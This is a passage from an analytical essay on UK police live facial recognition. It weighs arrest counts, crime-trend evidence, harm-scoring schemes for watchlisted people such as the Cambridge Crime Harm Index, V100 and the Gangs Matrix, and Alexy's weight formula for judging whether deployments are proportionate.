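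| London railway stations, February to July 2026 | more than 500,000 | 0 | no arrests |

The Essex total of 2.5 million comes from Big Brother Watch and the arrest figure from the force itself, so that row is only approximate. According to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026), the 22 resumed deployments produced 173 alerts, of which 143 led officers to intervene and 57 led to an arrest. The improvement in Essex could come from the updated software or from a better choice of places or names.

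The railway trial shows that a busy location does not guarantee finding people on a watchlist. The British Transport Police spent £320,786 on equipment hire and staff for 18 deployments, or nearly £18,000 each (Carter, 2026, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*). At the Metropolitan Police's rate, the half a million faces scanned would have included about 350 listed people, but the railway police found none. Perhaps the people on their lists rarely used those stations, or saw the signs and took another route. Either way, the deployments prevented no harm through arrests, however serious the listed offences. The force has since extended the trial by four months and expanded it to London Underground stations.

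### What the 962 arrests were worth

The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests following live facial recognition deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter concerned violence against women and girls, including suspected rape, strangulation and domestic abuse, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The 962 arrests brought the force's total since it began using the technology to more than 1,400, and the police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of those arrested.

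This count has no comparison group. It shows that the cameras led officers to wanted people, many of them sought for serious offences. Estimating the harm prevented would require knowing how dangerous these people were and how long they would otherwise have stayed free.

Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that the courts wanted 549 of the 962 people and the Metropolitan Police wanted 347. These categories record who wanted each person and do not measure the danger that person posed. A court may want someone who attacked a partner and fled, or someone who missed a hearing about a minor theft.

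The Metropolitan Police's published examples give some idea of how long people would have stayed free without the cameras. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes two people the cameras found in Croydon. One was a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years after an assault case from 2004, and the other was a man whom police had sought for voyeurism for more than six months. Officers would probably not have found the woman soon by other means, since they had failed for two decades. But the force reported no later offences by her, so her arrest may have prevented little harm, even though it let the court finish its case.

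Another man arrested in Croydon was a convicted sex offender of no fixed address who had failed to report to the police station in October 2025, as a court order required. Officers stopped him in January, and he received a four-month sentence. His arrest is a stronger argument for the cameras, because the police had no home to visit and the order was meant to protect other people.

The Home Office reports a Metropolitan Police estimate that staff costs per arrest are up to 25% lower with live facial recognition than with traditional tactics. If traditional tactics can make the same arrests at a higher cost, then much of the technology's benefit is the officers' time it saves, and the harm prevented depends on how they use that time.

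If each arrest made with the cameras takes 25% less staff time, the time spent on 962 arrests would have produced about 720 by traditional means. By this rough calculation, the cameras would have added about 240 arrests, a quarter of the published total. The calculation uses the upper limit of the force's estimate and leaves out the cost of equipment, which would reduce the gain. It also assumes that traditional tactics would find equally dangerous people. If the cameras are better at finding people with no address and no contact with their families, 240 is too low.

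The Home Office says the technology leads the police to people wanted for serious crimes "who might not have been caught otherwise". It did not put a monetary value on the benefits of new legislation, partly because it had not settled its scope, and it said it needed more evidence of how effective the technology is.

### Crime in Croydon

The fixed cameras in Croydon stood at the north and south ends of the high street. The Metropolitan Police ran 24 operations there over the six months, switching the cameras on only while officers were in the street. Of the 173 arrests, 37 were for breaches of court conditions. The force reported that 61% of the offences behind the arrests had taken place in Croydon, which supports the idea that a local watchlist raises the appearance probability.

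The force also reported that crime in the area had fallen by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls by 21%. A fall in crime measures benefit more directly than arrests do, because it concerns crimes that did not happen. Chiswick presented the fall as evidence that the cameras work.

The comparison is between one place and itself a year earlier, so anything else that changed in that year could explain the result. Crime might have been falling across London, or the council might have improved the lighting. The force chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and when places are chosen because their crime is unusually high, it tends to fall back towards its average whatever anyone does. The force also cited the success of earlier deployments there, so it may have used facial recognition during the baseline year too. That would make the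 fall understate the technology's effect, whereas the other problems would mostly make the fall overstate it.

The cameras' effect on crime is also in doubt because they ran for only about 100 hours (173 arrests at one every 35 minutes), little more than 2% of the six months. They could still have reduced crime while they were off if the people arrested would otherwise have committed many offences in the area, or if others stayed away because they did not know when the cameras were on. But specialist officers and neighbourhood teams were also on the street during each operation, and their presence alone might have discouraged crime.

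An older evaluation of ordinary CCTV shows how to deal with some of these problems. *Developing a Picture of CCTV in Southwark Town Centres* (Sarno, Hough and Bulos, 1999) examined four camera schemes in south London. It compared the areas with cameras to similar areas without them and to buffer zones, the streets just outside the cameras' range. Where possible, it used two years of crime figures from before the cameras were installed and two from after.

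In the year after installation, recorded crime in the camera areas fell by 10 to 12%, much like the figure for Croydon. It fell by less in the comparison areas, so some of the drop probably came from the cameras. In the buffer zones, except around Camberwell, it fell by at least as much as in the camera areas, which suggests offenders did not simply move to nearby streets. The cameras' effect could have spread beyond their range, or something else could have been reducing crime across the whole neighbourhood. Without the comparison areas and buffer zones, Sarno and colleagues could not have told how much of the fall to credit to the cameras.

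The Metropolitan Police told Computer Weekly that it would evaluate the Croydon pilot and had no plans to install permanent cameras elsewhere in London. Its later announcement, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, said it would bring fixed cameras to the West End and Soho by December 2026, building on the pilot's "success". Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* pointed out that the Croydon results appeared just as the police and the government were trying to legitimise wider use. That timing is a reason to want an independent evaluation, though it does not make the figures wrong.

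In Essex, by contrast, a Cambridge study found no noticeable impact on crime during or after deployments, according to Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. This is weak evidence that the deployments had no effect. A van that visits a town for a few hours and leads to three arrests could prevent an assault or two without visibly changing the town's crime figures, which vary by more than that from week to week.

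Police could run a better test fairly cheaply. London carried out 130 deployments in eight months, far more than the four schemes in Southwark. If the force listed suitable hotspots, randomly chose which ones received a van, and sent the same number of officers without a van to the rest, any lasting difference in recorded crime would be hard to attribute to anything but the cameras.

### What arrests leave out

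Defenders of the technology can fairly reply that arrests are too narrow a measure. The simplest example is that arrest counts leave out people whom the police find but have no reason to arrest. Essex Police says that its deployments have helped several people who were missing or at risk of harm. Finding a suicidal teenager might prevent more harm than all the arrests made that day, but it would not raise the arrest count.

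Arrest counts also omit deterrence, a larger but more doubtful benefit. London's policy says that live facial recognition may help to deter or disrupt crime as well as locate people. A marked van and a social media announcement could keep pickpockets away. If so, the cameras would find fewer people, and a low number of arrests may be a sign of success.

By this argument, no deployment could ever fail, because many arrests would show that the cameras catch offenders and no arrests would show that they deter them. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, made a sensible distinction after the railway trial. He told reporters that a shop succeeds if shoplifters stop coming in, but police who set out to catch people succeed when they catch them. A force that wants credit for deterrence should therefore state that aim before the deployment, then measure crime both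 there and in nearby streets, since an offender who avoids one high street may go to the next.

Arrest counts also don't measure reassurance. Transport for London, which runs the Underground, supports the cameras in its stations partly because fear of sexual harassment affects how women travel. If women who had avoided the late train began to take it, that would be a benefit even if the police arrested nobody. But cameras make some people more anxious. Recent polling found that Londoners worry about errors, racial bias, privacy and surveillance (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). Passenger numbers at stations with and without cameras would be the best evidence of which effect is larger.

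Finally, the cameras might spare innocent people from police attention. Essex Police argues that the technology is often less intrusive than other ways of identifying someone. Officers who have only a description, such as a tall man in his twenties with a beard, may stop several people before they find the right one, or never find him. By contrast, only 0.6% of alerts in 2025 identified the wrong person.

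The argument is sound if the cameras replace stops that officers would otherwise have made. The avoided stops would then count as a benefit, and could be a large one in a city where many people resent police stops. To test this, a force would have to compare the number of people its officers stopped for matching a description before it started using the vans with the number afterwards. If that number stays the same, the stops that follow alerts are additional.

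## Harm levels for listed people

The benefit of a deployment depends on who is on the watchlist, because finding a killer prevents more harm than finding someone who missed a court date. To compare one list with another, police have to give each listed person a harm level, a rank or number for the harm that person might cause or suffer. They can base it on the category of offence, look the offence up in a crime harm index, or calculate a score from the person's record.

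A harm level usually reflects how bad the harm would be but not how likely it is, while seriousness, as defined in the previous section, includes both.

### Categories of offence

The simplest method sorts offences into groups, such as serious and less serious, and gives the same rank to everyone listed for an offence in the same group. The EU's AI Act uses a list of offences, the Metropolitan Police sorts its watchlists into categories of people, and an academic model of proportionality has two harm levels. An officer can apply a category in seconds, and members of the public can work out whether it covers them.

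Categories are coarse. If robbery is one category, a boy who snatched a phone ranks alongside a man who held a knife to a shopkeeper's throat. Categories also can't be added up, because the labels "serious" and "less serious" don't specify how many less serious suspects would matter as much as one serious suspect. A force can therefore use them to decide who may go on a list, but not to work out the value of the whole list.

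### Crime harm indices

A crime harm index gives each offence a number for how much harm it causes. Ordinary crime statistics count every offence as one, which hides large differences in harm. The UK had 3,578,000 thefts and 729 homicides in the year to September 2019. Another 500 thefts would have raised the total as much as another 500 homicides, although the thefts would hardly have mattered and the homicides would have been a catastrophe.

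Three criminologists, Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud, published the Cambridge Crime Harm Index in 2016 to correct for this. It scores about 700 offences in England and Wales, according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Find the offence in the guidelines of the Sentencing Council, which advises judges on punishment.
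2. Take the starting point, the sentence a judge begins with before adjusting it for the details of the case.
3. If the starting point is a prison term, convert it into days. Homicide starts at 15 years, so it scores 15 × 365 = 5,475.
4. If it is a community sentence, count the hours of unpaid work. If it is a fine, count the eight-hour days someone on the minimum wage would need to earn the money, and round up.

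The lowest fine, Band A, is £60. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology's *Calculating Harm Scores for non-custodial offences* uses a minimum wage of £8.72 an hour. Earning £60 at that rate takes just under seven hours, so an offence with this fine scores 1.

| Starting point | Cambridge score, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 15 years in prison (homicide) | 5,475 |
| Five years in prison | 1,825 |
| One year in prison | 365 |
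| Band C fine | 3 |
| Band B fine | 2 |
| Band A fine | 1 |

The lowest scores in the Cambridge Crime Harm Index are partly a matter of convenience. After the minimum wage rose to £12.71, Eleanor Neyroud, who updates the index, tried recalculating the fines from a low-paid worker's weekly income after tax. The three bands came out at 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4 days, according to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?*. That would have put a Band C fine close to a community order, a heavier penalty, so she kept the old scores. This was sensible, but it means the lowest scores mainly keep penalties in the right order. Doubling an offence's score from 1 to 2 barely changes a city's crime figures, but it matters a lot when a watchlist holds hundreds of people at that level.

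The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistics agency, based its Crime Severity Score on the average sentences courts have passed. The Police Foundation's *Perspectives on Policing* (2017) describes the prototype, which covered more than 200 types of crime over five years. Possessing cannabis scored 3, shoplifting 13, burglary 438, robbery 746 and homicide 7,979.

The Cambridge researchers avoided actual sentences because these depend on the offender's history. A burglar with ten convictions usually gets a longer sentence than a first offender for the same burglary, although the victim has lost no more. Average sentences do have the advantage of showing what judges do with real cases, including the worst ones. The criminologist Matthew Ashby compared the two measures and found that they give substantially different results.

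The difference between the two indices could decide the outcome for a watchlist. One homicide equals about 614 shopliftings on the ONS prototype. On the Cambridge index, it equals about 2,738, more than four times as many, if the starting point for shoplifting is a Band B fine.

Neither measure began as a way of rating people in a street. ONS (2016) presented its score as a way to understand the mix of crime and the demand on police, and ONS warns that changes in how police record crime affect the score. The Cambridge researchers hoped that police would use their index to find the most harmful offenders. But sentences reflect blame as well as harm. A careless driver who kills a pedestrian gets a shorter sentence than a murderer, though both have killed someone. Both measures also give the same score to two suspects linked to the same offence, even if one is likely to offend again tomorrow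 and the other never will.

### Scores for individuals

The Metropolitan Police has long scored individuals, and its first large attempt, the Gangs Violence Matrix, went badly. The force set it up in 2012, after the 2011 riots. Officers could add anyone they had identified as a gang member if reliable intelligence from more than one source supported this. The force scored each person on evidence of violence and weapons offences, and on intelligence about access to weapons or about involvement in, or risk from, gang violence. It used the score to place them in a red, amber or green group. The database held 3,881 people at its peak in August 2017, according to the BBC's *Gang Violence Matrix*.

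Most people listed on the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix were not very dangerous by the force's own measure. Amnesty International found that 40% had a score of zero, meaning the police had no record of them being involved in violence. It also found that 64% were rated green, the lowest harm level, and fewer than 5% red, the highest. Three quarters had been victims of violence. Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws* reports these figures along with the force's operating rules, which required people to reach a threshold score to be listed. If 40% scored zero, officers either ignored the threshold or set it so low that it excluded nobody.

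After an investigation, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) served an enforcement notice on the Metropolitan Police in November 2018. It accepted that tackling violent gang crime was a valid purpose but found the use of the database unlawful, according to the ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*. The police had not properly distinguished victims from offenders and had shared the data more widely than necessary. Recipients included housing associations, schools and jobcentres.

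No court ruled on the Matrix. The civil liberties group Liberty brought a case for Awate Suleiman, a musician, and Unjust UK, a campaign group, but the force settled in November 2022, a week before the hearing. It accepted that the way it ran the Matrix was unlawful and breached the right to private life, and agreed to remove more than a thousand names, according to Liberty's *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022). The police had not listed Suleiman, but he had spent more than 30 months trying to find out whether they had.

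The force had a serious argument for the Matrix. Among 7,000 people who had been on it for five years, convictions, cautions and warnings rose before listing, fell sharply after it, and kept falling after removal. But some of that fall would have happened anyway, because officers tended to add people when their offending was at its height, and most young offenders commit fewer crimes as they grow older. The force stopped using the Matrix in February 2024.

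V100, which the Metropolitan Police launched in 2023, ranks men suspected of violence against women and girls by a calculated score instead of officers' impressions. Each month, software finds every adult named as a suspect in the past 365 days in at least two crime reports for offences on different dates, and adds up the Cambridge scores of their alleged offences. The number ranked was about 35,000 according to the force's *Data Protection Impact Assessment for VAWG 100 project* (2023), and almost 60,000 by 2026 according to its *Met cuts harm against women by London's most dangerous men*. Officers look only at the top 100, check each name for mistakes, and assign an average of about 15 new men a month to local investigators.

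Because scores are added together, a man accused of six offences with a five-year starting point scores 6 × 1,825 = 10,950, the same as a man accused of two murders. A man accused of one murder and nothing else is not listed, because the rules require two reports.

The top scores exceed 10,000 and the bottom half of the list scores 11 or less. The force concludes that the top 100 are thousands of times more dangerous than most of the others. The scores measure the sentences that the alleged offences might attract, not the chance that each man will attack someone next month. Still, in an early analysis 92% of the top 100 faced an allegation of murder or rape, and by March 2025 prosecutors had charged 126 of the men with 574 offences. This is much better evidence that the list targets dangerous people than anything the Matrix produced.

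The force applied the four-step *Bank Mellat* test to V100 and judged it proportionate because it concentrates on a small number of men facing the most serious allegations. That reasoning suits a tool that decides whom detectives investigate first, because the tool intrudes on the men themselves. If the police used a V100 score to justify a camera van, the score would also have to justify scanning everyone else in the street. That is a question of wide proportionality, which the assessment did not need to address.

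### Past offences and future danger

Harm levels are based on what someone has done or may have done, while the benefit of finding that person lies in the future. The woman arrested in Croydon over a 2004 assault case would have had the same Cambridge score in 2026 as on the day of the offence, even if she had committed no further offences.

V100 has the opposite weakness, because it counts only the past 365 days. A man who leaves prison after serving four years for rape starts with a score of zero. According to the Metropolitan Police's *VAWG 100* (2024), local commanders questioned the one-year limit when the force consulted them. They also asked why the cut-off came at the hundredth man rather than the hundred and first. The force could reply that any cut-off is arbitrary and that detectives can handle only a limited number of cases.

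### Suspicion and conviction

V100 can score a man on allegations alone. While testing it, officers found a man high on the list because someone had accused him of murder, although detectives had closed the investigation into him and charged another suspect. The officers who review the names would have caught this, and they must leave out any offence of which a court has acquitted someone. But an allegation against an innocent man still counts in full if nobody has cleared him.

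A proportionality test can account for suspicion by multiplying the harm score by the probability of guilt. A man with a 40% chance of being the killer would score 0.4 × 5,475 = 2,190. Detectives rarely put such numbers on their suspicions, and the numbers would be hard to check. Without them, a person named in a rumour scores the same as one who has confessed, unless the watchlist has a minimum standard of suspicion for entry.

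The scheme does not require convictions, but the force's equality assessment repeatedly calls the people on the list offenders and perpetrators, and describes them as having committed the offences. Officers who read it may approach a suspect as if that person had already been convicted.

### People wanted by a court

More than half of the 962 people arrested in London were wanted by the courts. One of them might have missed a hearing about an offence that normally brings a £60 fine. That offence scores 1 on the Cambridge index, and the total expected harm if she stays free is close to zero.

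A court still has a reason to pursue someone who misses a hearing over a minor offence, since fines and bail mean little if people can ignore them without consequence. A crime harm index does not account for that reason because it measures harm to victims. The strength of the reason also depends on how many people fail to appear, not on anything about the individual. Giving all warrants the same low rank would put this person level with a man who fled before his trial for rape. Scoring the offence behind the warrant separates the two, and a second, smaller score could reflect the failure to appear.

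### Missing people and victims

A missing person's harm level is based on the harm that person may suffer. For example, an elderly man with dementia who has walked out of a care home on a freezing evening has committed no offence, so he scores zero on a crime index. If he has a 4% chance of dying before morning, and a death counts the same as a homicide, he scores 0.04 × 5,475 = 219, more than a hundred people suspected of offences with Band B fines combined.

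The number helps an officer to rank the search for the man with dementia, but putting him on the same scale as suspects is risky. The Matrix used the same three colours to grade people at risk of violence and people likely to commit it, and the ICO criticised the force for failing to separate the two groups. A list that ranked him at 219 would need to make clear to the officer who stops him that he is at risk and not a threat to others.

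### Biased and stale records

Any score reproduces the faults of the records it is based on. In its equality assessment for V100, the Metropolitan Police admits that victims under-report sexual and domestic crimes, that officers under-record them, and that witnesses' prejudices may influence whether they report a crime. It argues that the police do not create the disparity, because victims and witnesses name the suspects in at least 80% of reports. That is a fair reply to the charge that officers pick names by race, but the scores still reflect any bias in the reports and miss men whose victims never came forward.

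The Matrix had a worse problem, because the bias was not just in recorded crime. In October 2022 the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime found that young Black men made up a larger share of the Matrix than of either recorded offenders or recorded victims. According to the Metropolitan Police, the office could not rule out ethnicity as a cause. The force now uses the Violence Harm Assessment instead. This draws on the Cambridge and ONS scores, and officers can no longer adjust a score by hand, Computer Weekly reports. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026), there were 1,632 people on it in July 2026. Officers had described 62% of them as Black, while 45% had described themselves that way and another 15% gave no ethnicity. More than a quarter were under 18.

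Harm scores also depend on how they treat old records. The Violence Harm Assessment cuts the score from a crime report by a third after every 12 months. If the cuts compound, a report worth 900 points falls to 600 after a year and 400 after two. V100 keeps the whole score for 365 days and then drops it entirely. Gradual decay seems closer to how danger fades, although a third may not be exactly the right amount.

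Even a good harm score goes out of date quickly. The Violence Harm Assessment listed about 1,572 people in March 2026. By July, 710 of them, roughly 45%, no longer qualified, and 770 people had joined. A force still using the March names as its watchlist in July would have been searching for about 700 people who no longer met its criteria.

### Immigration breaches

The Home Office uses live facial recognition at some ports to find people who return to Britain after being deported. Its first policy, in November 2025, limited the list to people under a deportation order, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports*. Version 2.0 of the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, from February 2026, adds people wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime. The accompanying *IE LFR Legal Mandate* extends this to anyone liable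 to arrest for such a crime.

An index of harm to victims is a poor fit for people who return in breach of a deportation order, because someone who enters the country unlawfully need not have hurt anybody. The Cambridge researchers sometimes score a new offence by borrowing the value of a similar one. They could do that here, but the result would measure how strictly the law controls entry. The reason for the deportation also matters. The government can deport a man because he has served a sentence for rape, and in some cases it can also deport his wife and children. Putting everyone who returns in a single category gives them all the same rank.

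The obvious remedy is to record the danger a person poses separately from the state's interest in enforcing the order. The man convicted of rape would rank high on danger. Only the enforcement interest would count against his wife, and the Home Office would have to argue that this justified scanning the faces of everyone leaving a ferry. It has a limited argument, because some travellers avoid formal checks by using routes within the Common Travel Area, which covers Britain and Ireland. The policy also aims only for a false alert rate below one in 1,000, whereas London's police had a rate of about one in 290,000 in 2025.

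### Sex offenders at the Notting Hill Carnival

People who are under legal restrictions but have broken none of them are the hardest group to assign a harm level. Registered sex offenders, for example, must by law keep the police informed of their address and other details. At the August 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in west London, cameras led to 214 alerts, 121 arrests and 86 stops of registered sex offenders. Officers arrested seven of the 86 for breaching their conditions or notification requirements, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Notting Hill Carnival policing operation*. The year before, they had stopped 30 and found three in breach.

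The three methods of setting a harm level give different results for these men. Ranking by category places them high, as registered sex offenders. The Cambridge index gives each man the score of his original offence, which could be anything from a few points to several thousand. V100 would give most of them no score, because it requires two reports in the past year.

If each alert concerned a different person and every stop of a registered offender followed an alert, then 128 alerts concerned other people, and 114 of those (89%) ended in arrest, compared with 8% for registered offenders. Almost all the alerts that led to no arrest were checks on men on the register who turned out to be complying, or whom officers at least had no grounds to arrest.

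The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites the seven arrests as evidence that the technology helps police manage sex offenders. The arrests have some value, and earlier checks have found serious breaches. After an alert in Lewisham in July 2025, officers found that a man was using a private browsing app to hide his search history, and a court jailed him for 20 months. But the Carnival figures don't show what the seven had done. A man who forgot to report a change of address and a man who had approached a child would each count as one breach.

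They also do not show that the police needed the cameras. Registered offenders have to tell the police where they live, so officers can normally visit them at home without scanning a crowd. If home visits find breaches in about one case in twelve, as the Carnival stops did, the cameras add convenience but little protection. The force could easily make this comparison from its own records.

The necessity argument is much stronger for people who were legally banned from the event. The Probation Service, which supervises people after prison, had attached conditions to the licences of sex offenders it thought likely to attend, and police had used bail conditions to ban more than 330 other people. An alert at the Carnival for anyone in either group would be evidence of a breach that a home visit could not reveal. A list limited to banned people would have had a clear aim. Registered offenders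 who were free to attend did nothing wrong by attending, and a public stop exposed them to a restriction that no court had imposed. They are liable to the duties that come with registration, but it is much less obvious that they are also liable to a police check whenever they join a crowd.

Supporters can argue that the checks deter offenders, who may stay away or behave better if they expect the police to recognise them. This would benefit the children in the crowd, but the police have counted only the men who came, so their figures do not show how many stayed away.

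### One murder suspect and 400 shoplifting suspects

Watchlists usually include people with widely different harm levels. In Edward Bridges's case, the list for the van in Queen Street had more than 900 names, and only one person on it was suspected of a serious crime. To judge such a list as a whole, a force has to combine the individual levels, most obviously by taking the highest, the sum or the average.

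Suppose a list holds 400 people suspected of shoplifting, each scored at 2 on the Cambridge index, and the police then add a murder suspect scored at 5,475. Suppose also that the force allows a deployment only if the list scores at least 365, equivalent to a starting point of one year in prison.

| How the force scores the list | 400 shoplifting suspects | The same 400 and a murder suspect |
|---|---|---|
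| Worst member | 2, not allowed | 5,475, allowed |
| Sum | 800, allowed | 6,275, allowed |
| Average | 2, not allowed | about 16, not allowed |

Suppose a watchlist contains 400 shoplifters, and the police could not justify a deployment to find them. If the list is scored by its most serious member, adding one murder suspect makes the whole list acceptable, and the police may then arrest shoplifters throughout the deployment. An officer who wanted to search for shoplifters would only need to find a murder suspect to add.

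If the scores are added together, a list can pass any threshold without a serious offender on it, provided it has enough people suspected of small offences. At 2 points each, 183 shoplifting suspects pass a threshold of 365, and 2,738 score higher than one murderer. On the ONS prototype, which gives shoplifting 13 points, the equivalent numbers are 29 and 614. The force's choice of index would therefore decide the result before anyone had assessed the place to be watched.

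Averaging prevents both results but creates another problem. A list containing only the murder suspect scores 5,475, so the police may search for him. Adding the 400 shoplifters lowers the average to 16, so the police may no longer search for him, although he is just as dangerous and they are just as likely to find him. A force could also raise its average by deleting low-scoring names, even though this makes finding the remaining people no more valuable.

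None of the three methods accounts for how likely each listed person is to walk past. If nobody has seen the murder suspect nearby, his chance of appearing might be one in 1,000, while the shoplifting suspects live locally and might each have a chance of one in 100. The deployment would then find an average of four shoplifting suspects and 0.001 murder suspects, or 4,000 shoplifting suspects for every murder suspect. Weighting the scores by these chances gives 8 points for the shoplifting suspects and about 5.5 for the murder suspect, so the shoplifting suspects make up most of the total.

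If police have already deployed a camera van to find a murder suspect, adding shoplifting suspects to the watchlist does not increase the number of people scanned. Defenders of mixed lists therefore argue that a force might as well look for both. But the extra names produce more false alerts, and the shoplifting suspects lose some privacy too.

Whether the reply applies depends on whether the police would still send the van if the shoplifters were taken off the list. If they would send it for the murder suspect alone, the benefit of finding the shoplifters has to justify only the additional false alerts and the intrusion on the shoplifters themselves. If they would not, the shoplifters are the real reason for the deployment, and the benefit of finding them has to justify scanning everyone in the street.

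### Remedies and their costs

A police force could require a separate justification for each person on the list. This would remove people with a score of zero, men cleared of the offence that put them there, and registered offenders whom officers could visit at home. At five minutes a name, an average London list would take about 1,300 hours, or eight months of an officer's time. Later lists would take less time because most names stay on from one deployment to the next, but justifications become outdated, as scores do. To save time, officers would probably paste in the same sentence for every shoplifter, which would again sort people by category.

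Justifying each listing separately also does not show that the deployment as a whole is proportionate. There might be a good reason to list each of 400 shoplifting suspects, and the deployment could still be excessive.

Running a separate deployment for each harm level would prevent a murder suspect's place on the list from helping to justify the search for people suspected of lesser crimes. One van would search for people suspected of grave crimes and another for the rest, and each deployment would have to pass the proportionality test on its own. But two six-hour deployments on the same street would scan about 40,000 people instead of 20,000. Splitting the six hours between the lists would keep the total at 20,000 but roughly halve the chance of catching the murder suspect, who might walk past while the van was searching for shoplifters.

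A version that needs fewer resources uses one van and one crowd, but the officer must justify each harm level in writing as if it were the only one. If the grave cases justify the deployment, the officer can add the lesser ones because they bring little extra burden. If they don't, the lesser cases have to justify the whole deployment. This requires an honest estimate of how likely the people at the top of the list are to appear, since an officer who assumes that the murder suspect will come can justify almost any deployment.

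A minimum harm level for entry to the list is the simplest rule to state and the easiest for the public to check. In a response to the Home Office consultation, Gikay (2026) proposed barring some categories of offence from justifying a deployment, and requiring independent authorisation, in addition to the police's own, for deployments that need closer scrutiny. The first proposal would stop a list of shoplifters from passing the proportionality test just because it is long. Officers might still be able to add shoplifters to a list already justified by a murder suspect, so the proposal would work best if each harm level also needed its own justification.

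Minimum harm levels exclude some people whom the police have good reason to find. The man from the earlier example who broke a court order to stay away from his former partner might score very low for the breach, even though he had a 30% chance of assaulting her within a month. Missing people score nothing on a crime index, so they would need an exemption. A minimum also gives officers a reason to overstate offences, for example by recording a theft that involved a scuffle as a robbery so that the suspect qualifies.

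Police would also have to enforce the minimum, and a threshold can mean little in practice, as the 40% of people on the Matrix with a score of zero show. The government's planned law may not help much with mixed lists. Ministers want to allow facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people could be in an area, but with 15,000 names on the list, some nearly always could be.

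## Formulas and scoring schemes for weighing a right against an aim

A harm level describes only one side of the balance, the other being the privacy loss of everyone the cameras scan. In Edward Bridges's case, the Court of Appeal said that comparing the two calls for judgement, not mathematics. Legal theorists and researchers have tried to structure that judgement, some with numbers and others with lists of questions.

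### Alexy's weight formula

The best-known formula comes from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Critics such as Jürgen Habermas had argued that courts have no rational standards for balancing and so weigh rights arbitrarily or out of habit. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, replied that balancing follows a rule: the more a decision damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. His formula turns the rule into a fraction. For a facial recognition deployment, it would compare privacy with safety:

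*weight of privacy = (I × W × R for privacy) ÷ (I × W × R for safety)*

- *I* is the degree of interference. For privacy, this is how badly the deployment would affect the right. For safety, it is how badly safety would suffer if the police left the cameras off.
- *W* is the abstract weight, the importance of a principle apart from the facts of any case. The right to life has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes.
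- *R* is the reliability of the premises, or how sure the decision-maker can be of the facts on that side.

Alexy grades interference and abstract weight as light, moderate or serious, with values of 1, 2 and 4. Reliability is 1 if the premises are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. Privacy prevails if the result is above 1, and safety prevails if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, and the state may choose whether to act.

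A German case shows how a court arrives at the grades. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A regional court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression (4). It thought "born murderer", one of a series of joke surnames, did the officer moderate harm at most (2). The result was at least 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so free expression prevailed. But the court considered it humiliating to call a disabled man a "cripple", and therefore a serious harm (4). That gave 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and the court accepted damages for that word.

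The same method applies to the case of the stabbing suspect on the shopping street, here with illustrative grades. Privacy has a moderate abstract weight and life a serious one. Reliability on the privacy side is 1 because the cameras will certainly scan people, but it is only plausible that the van will prevent another stabbing.

| | Stabbing suspect, each scan judged alone | Stabbing suspect, crowd's loss judged serious | Bicycle thief, each scan judged alone |
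|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy: I × W × R | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Aim: I × W × R | 4 × 4 × ½ = 8 | 4 × 4 × ½ = 8 | 1 × 2 × ½ = 1 |
| Result | ¼ | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome | The aim prevails | Stalemate | Privacy prevails |

The first two columns differ only in whether the intrusions on 20,000 people are added together, the question on which Bridges's lawyers and the Court of Appeal disagreed. The formula can't be used to settle that question, but it shows how much the result depends on it. In the bicycle case, privacy prevails only because the police are unsure that the van will work. If they were certain, the result would be a stalemate.

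The formula handles small probabilities badly. If the police have no idea where the stabbing suspect is and send the van to a hotspot across London, the probability that he appears there, and with it the expected benefit, falls to a two-hundredth of what it was. But the lowest reliability grade, ¼, only halves the figure for safety in the first column, from 8 to 4. The result would be ½, and the formula would still favour the deployment.

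Alexy allows finer scales and suggests one with nine grades, from "very trivial" to "very serious", with values from 1 to 256. He thinks people could not make sense of a much finer scale, with labels such as "seriously slightly moderate". Nine grades of reliability would cover the fall in the probability that the suspect will appear. But an officer would have to estimate that probability to choose a grade, and might as well use the estimate itself.

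The formula can also be run backwards to check whether a judgement is consistent. When the Federal Constitutional Court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis, it called the legislature's factual premises only "maintainable", which Alexy scores at ½. Even if the danger to public health was serious (4), the ban's side of the fraction was 4 × ½ = 2. With equal abstract weights, the court could uphold the ban only if the loss of liberty was no more than moderate. Likewise, a court that approves a camera van on plausible premises cannot call the privacy loss serious unless it gives safety a higher abstract weight.

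A recent Spanish-language article, *Una vez más*, objects that Alexy's rule of balancing only limits the discretion of whoever decides, while his formula determines whether the right or the aim prevails. If that is correct, a result of ¼ means that the police may send the van, not that they should.

### The SURVEILLE scores

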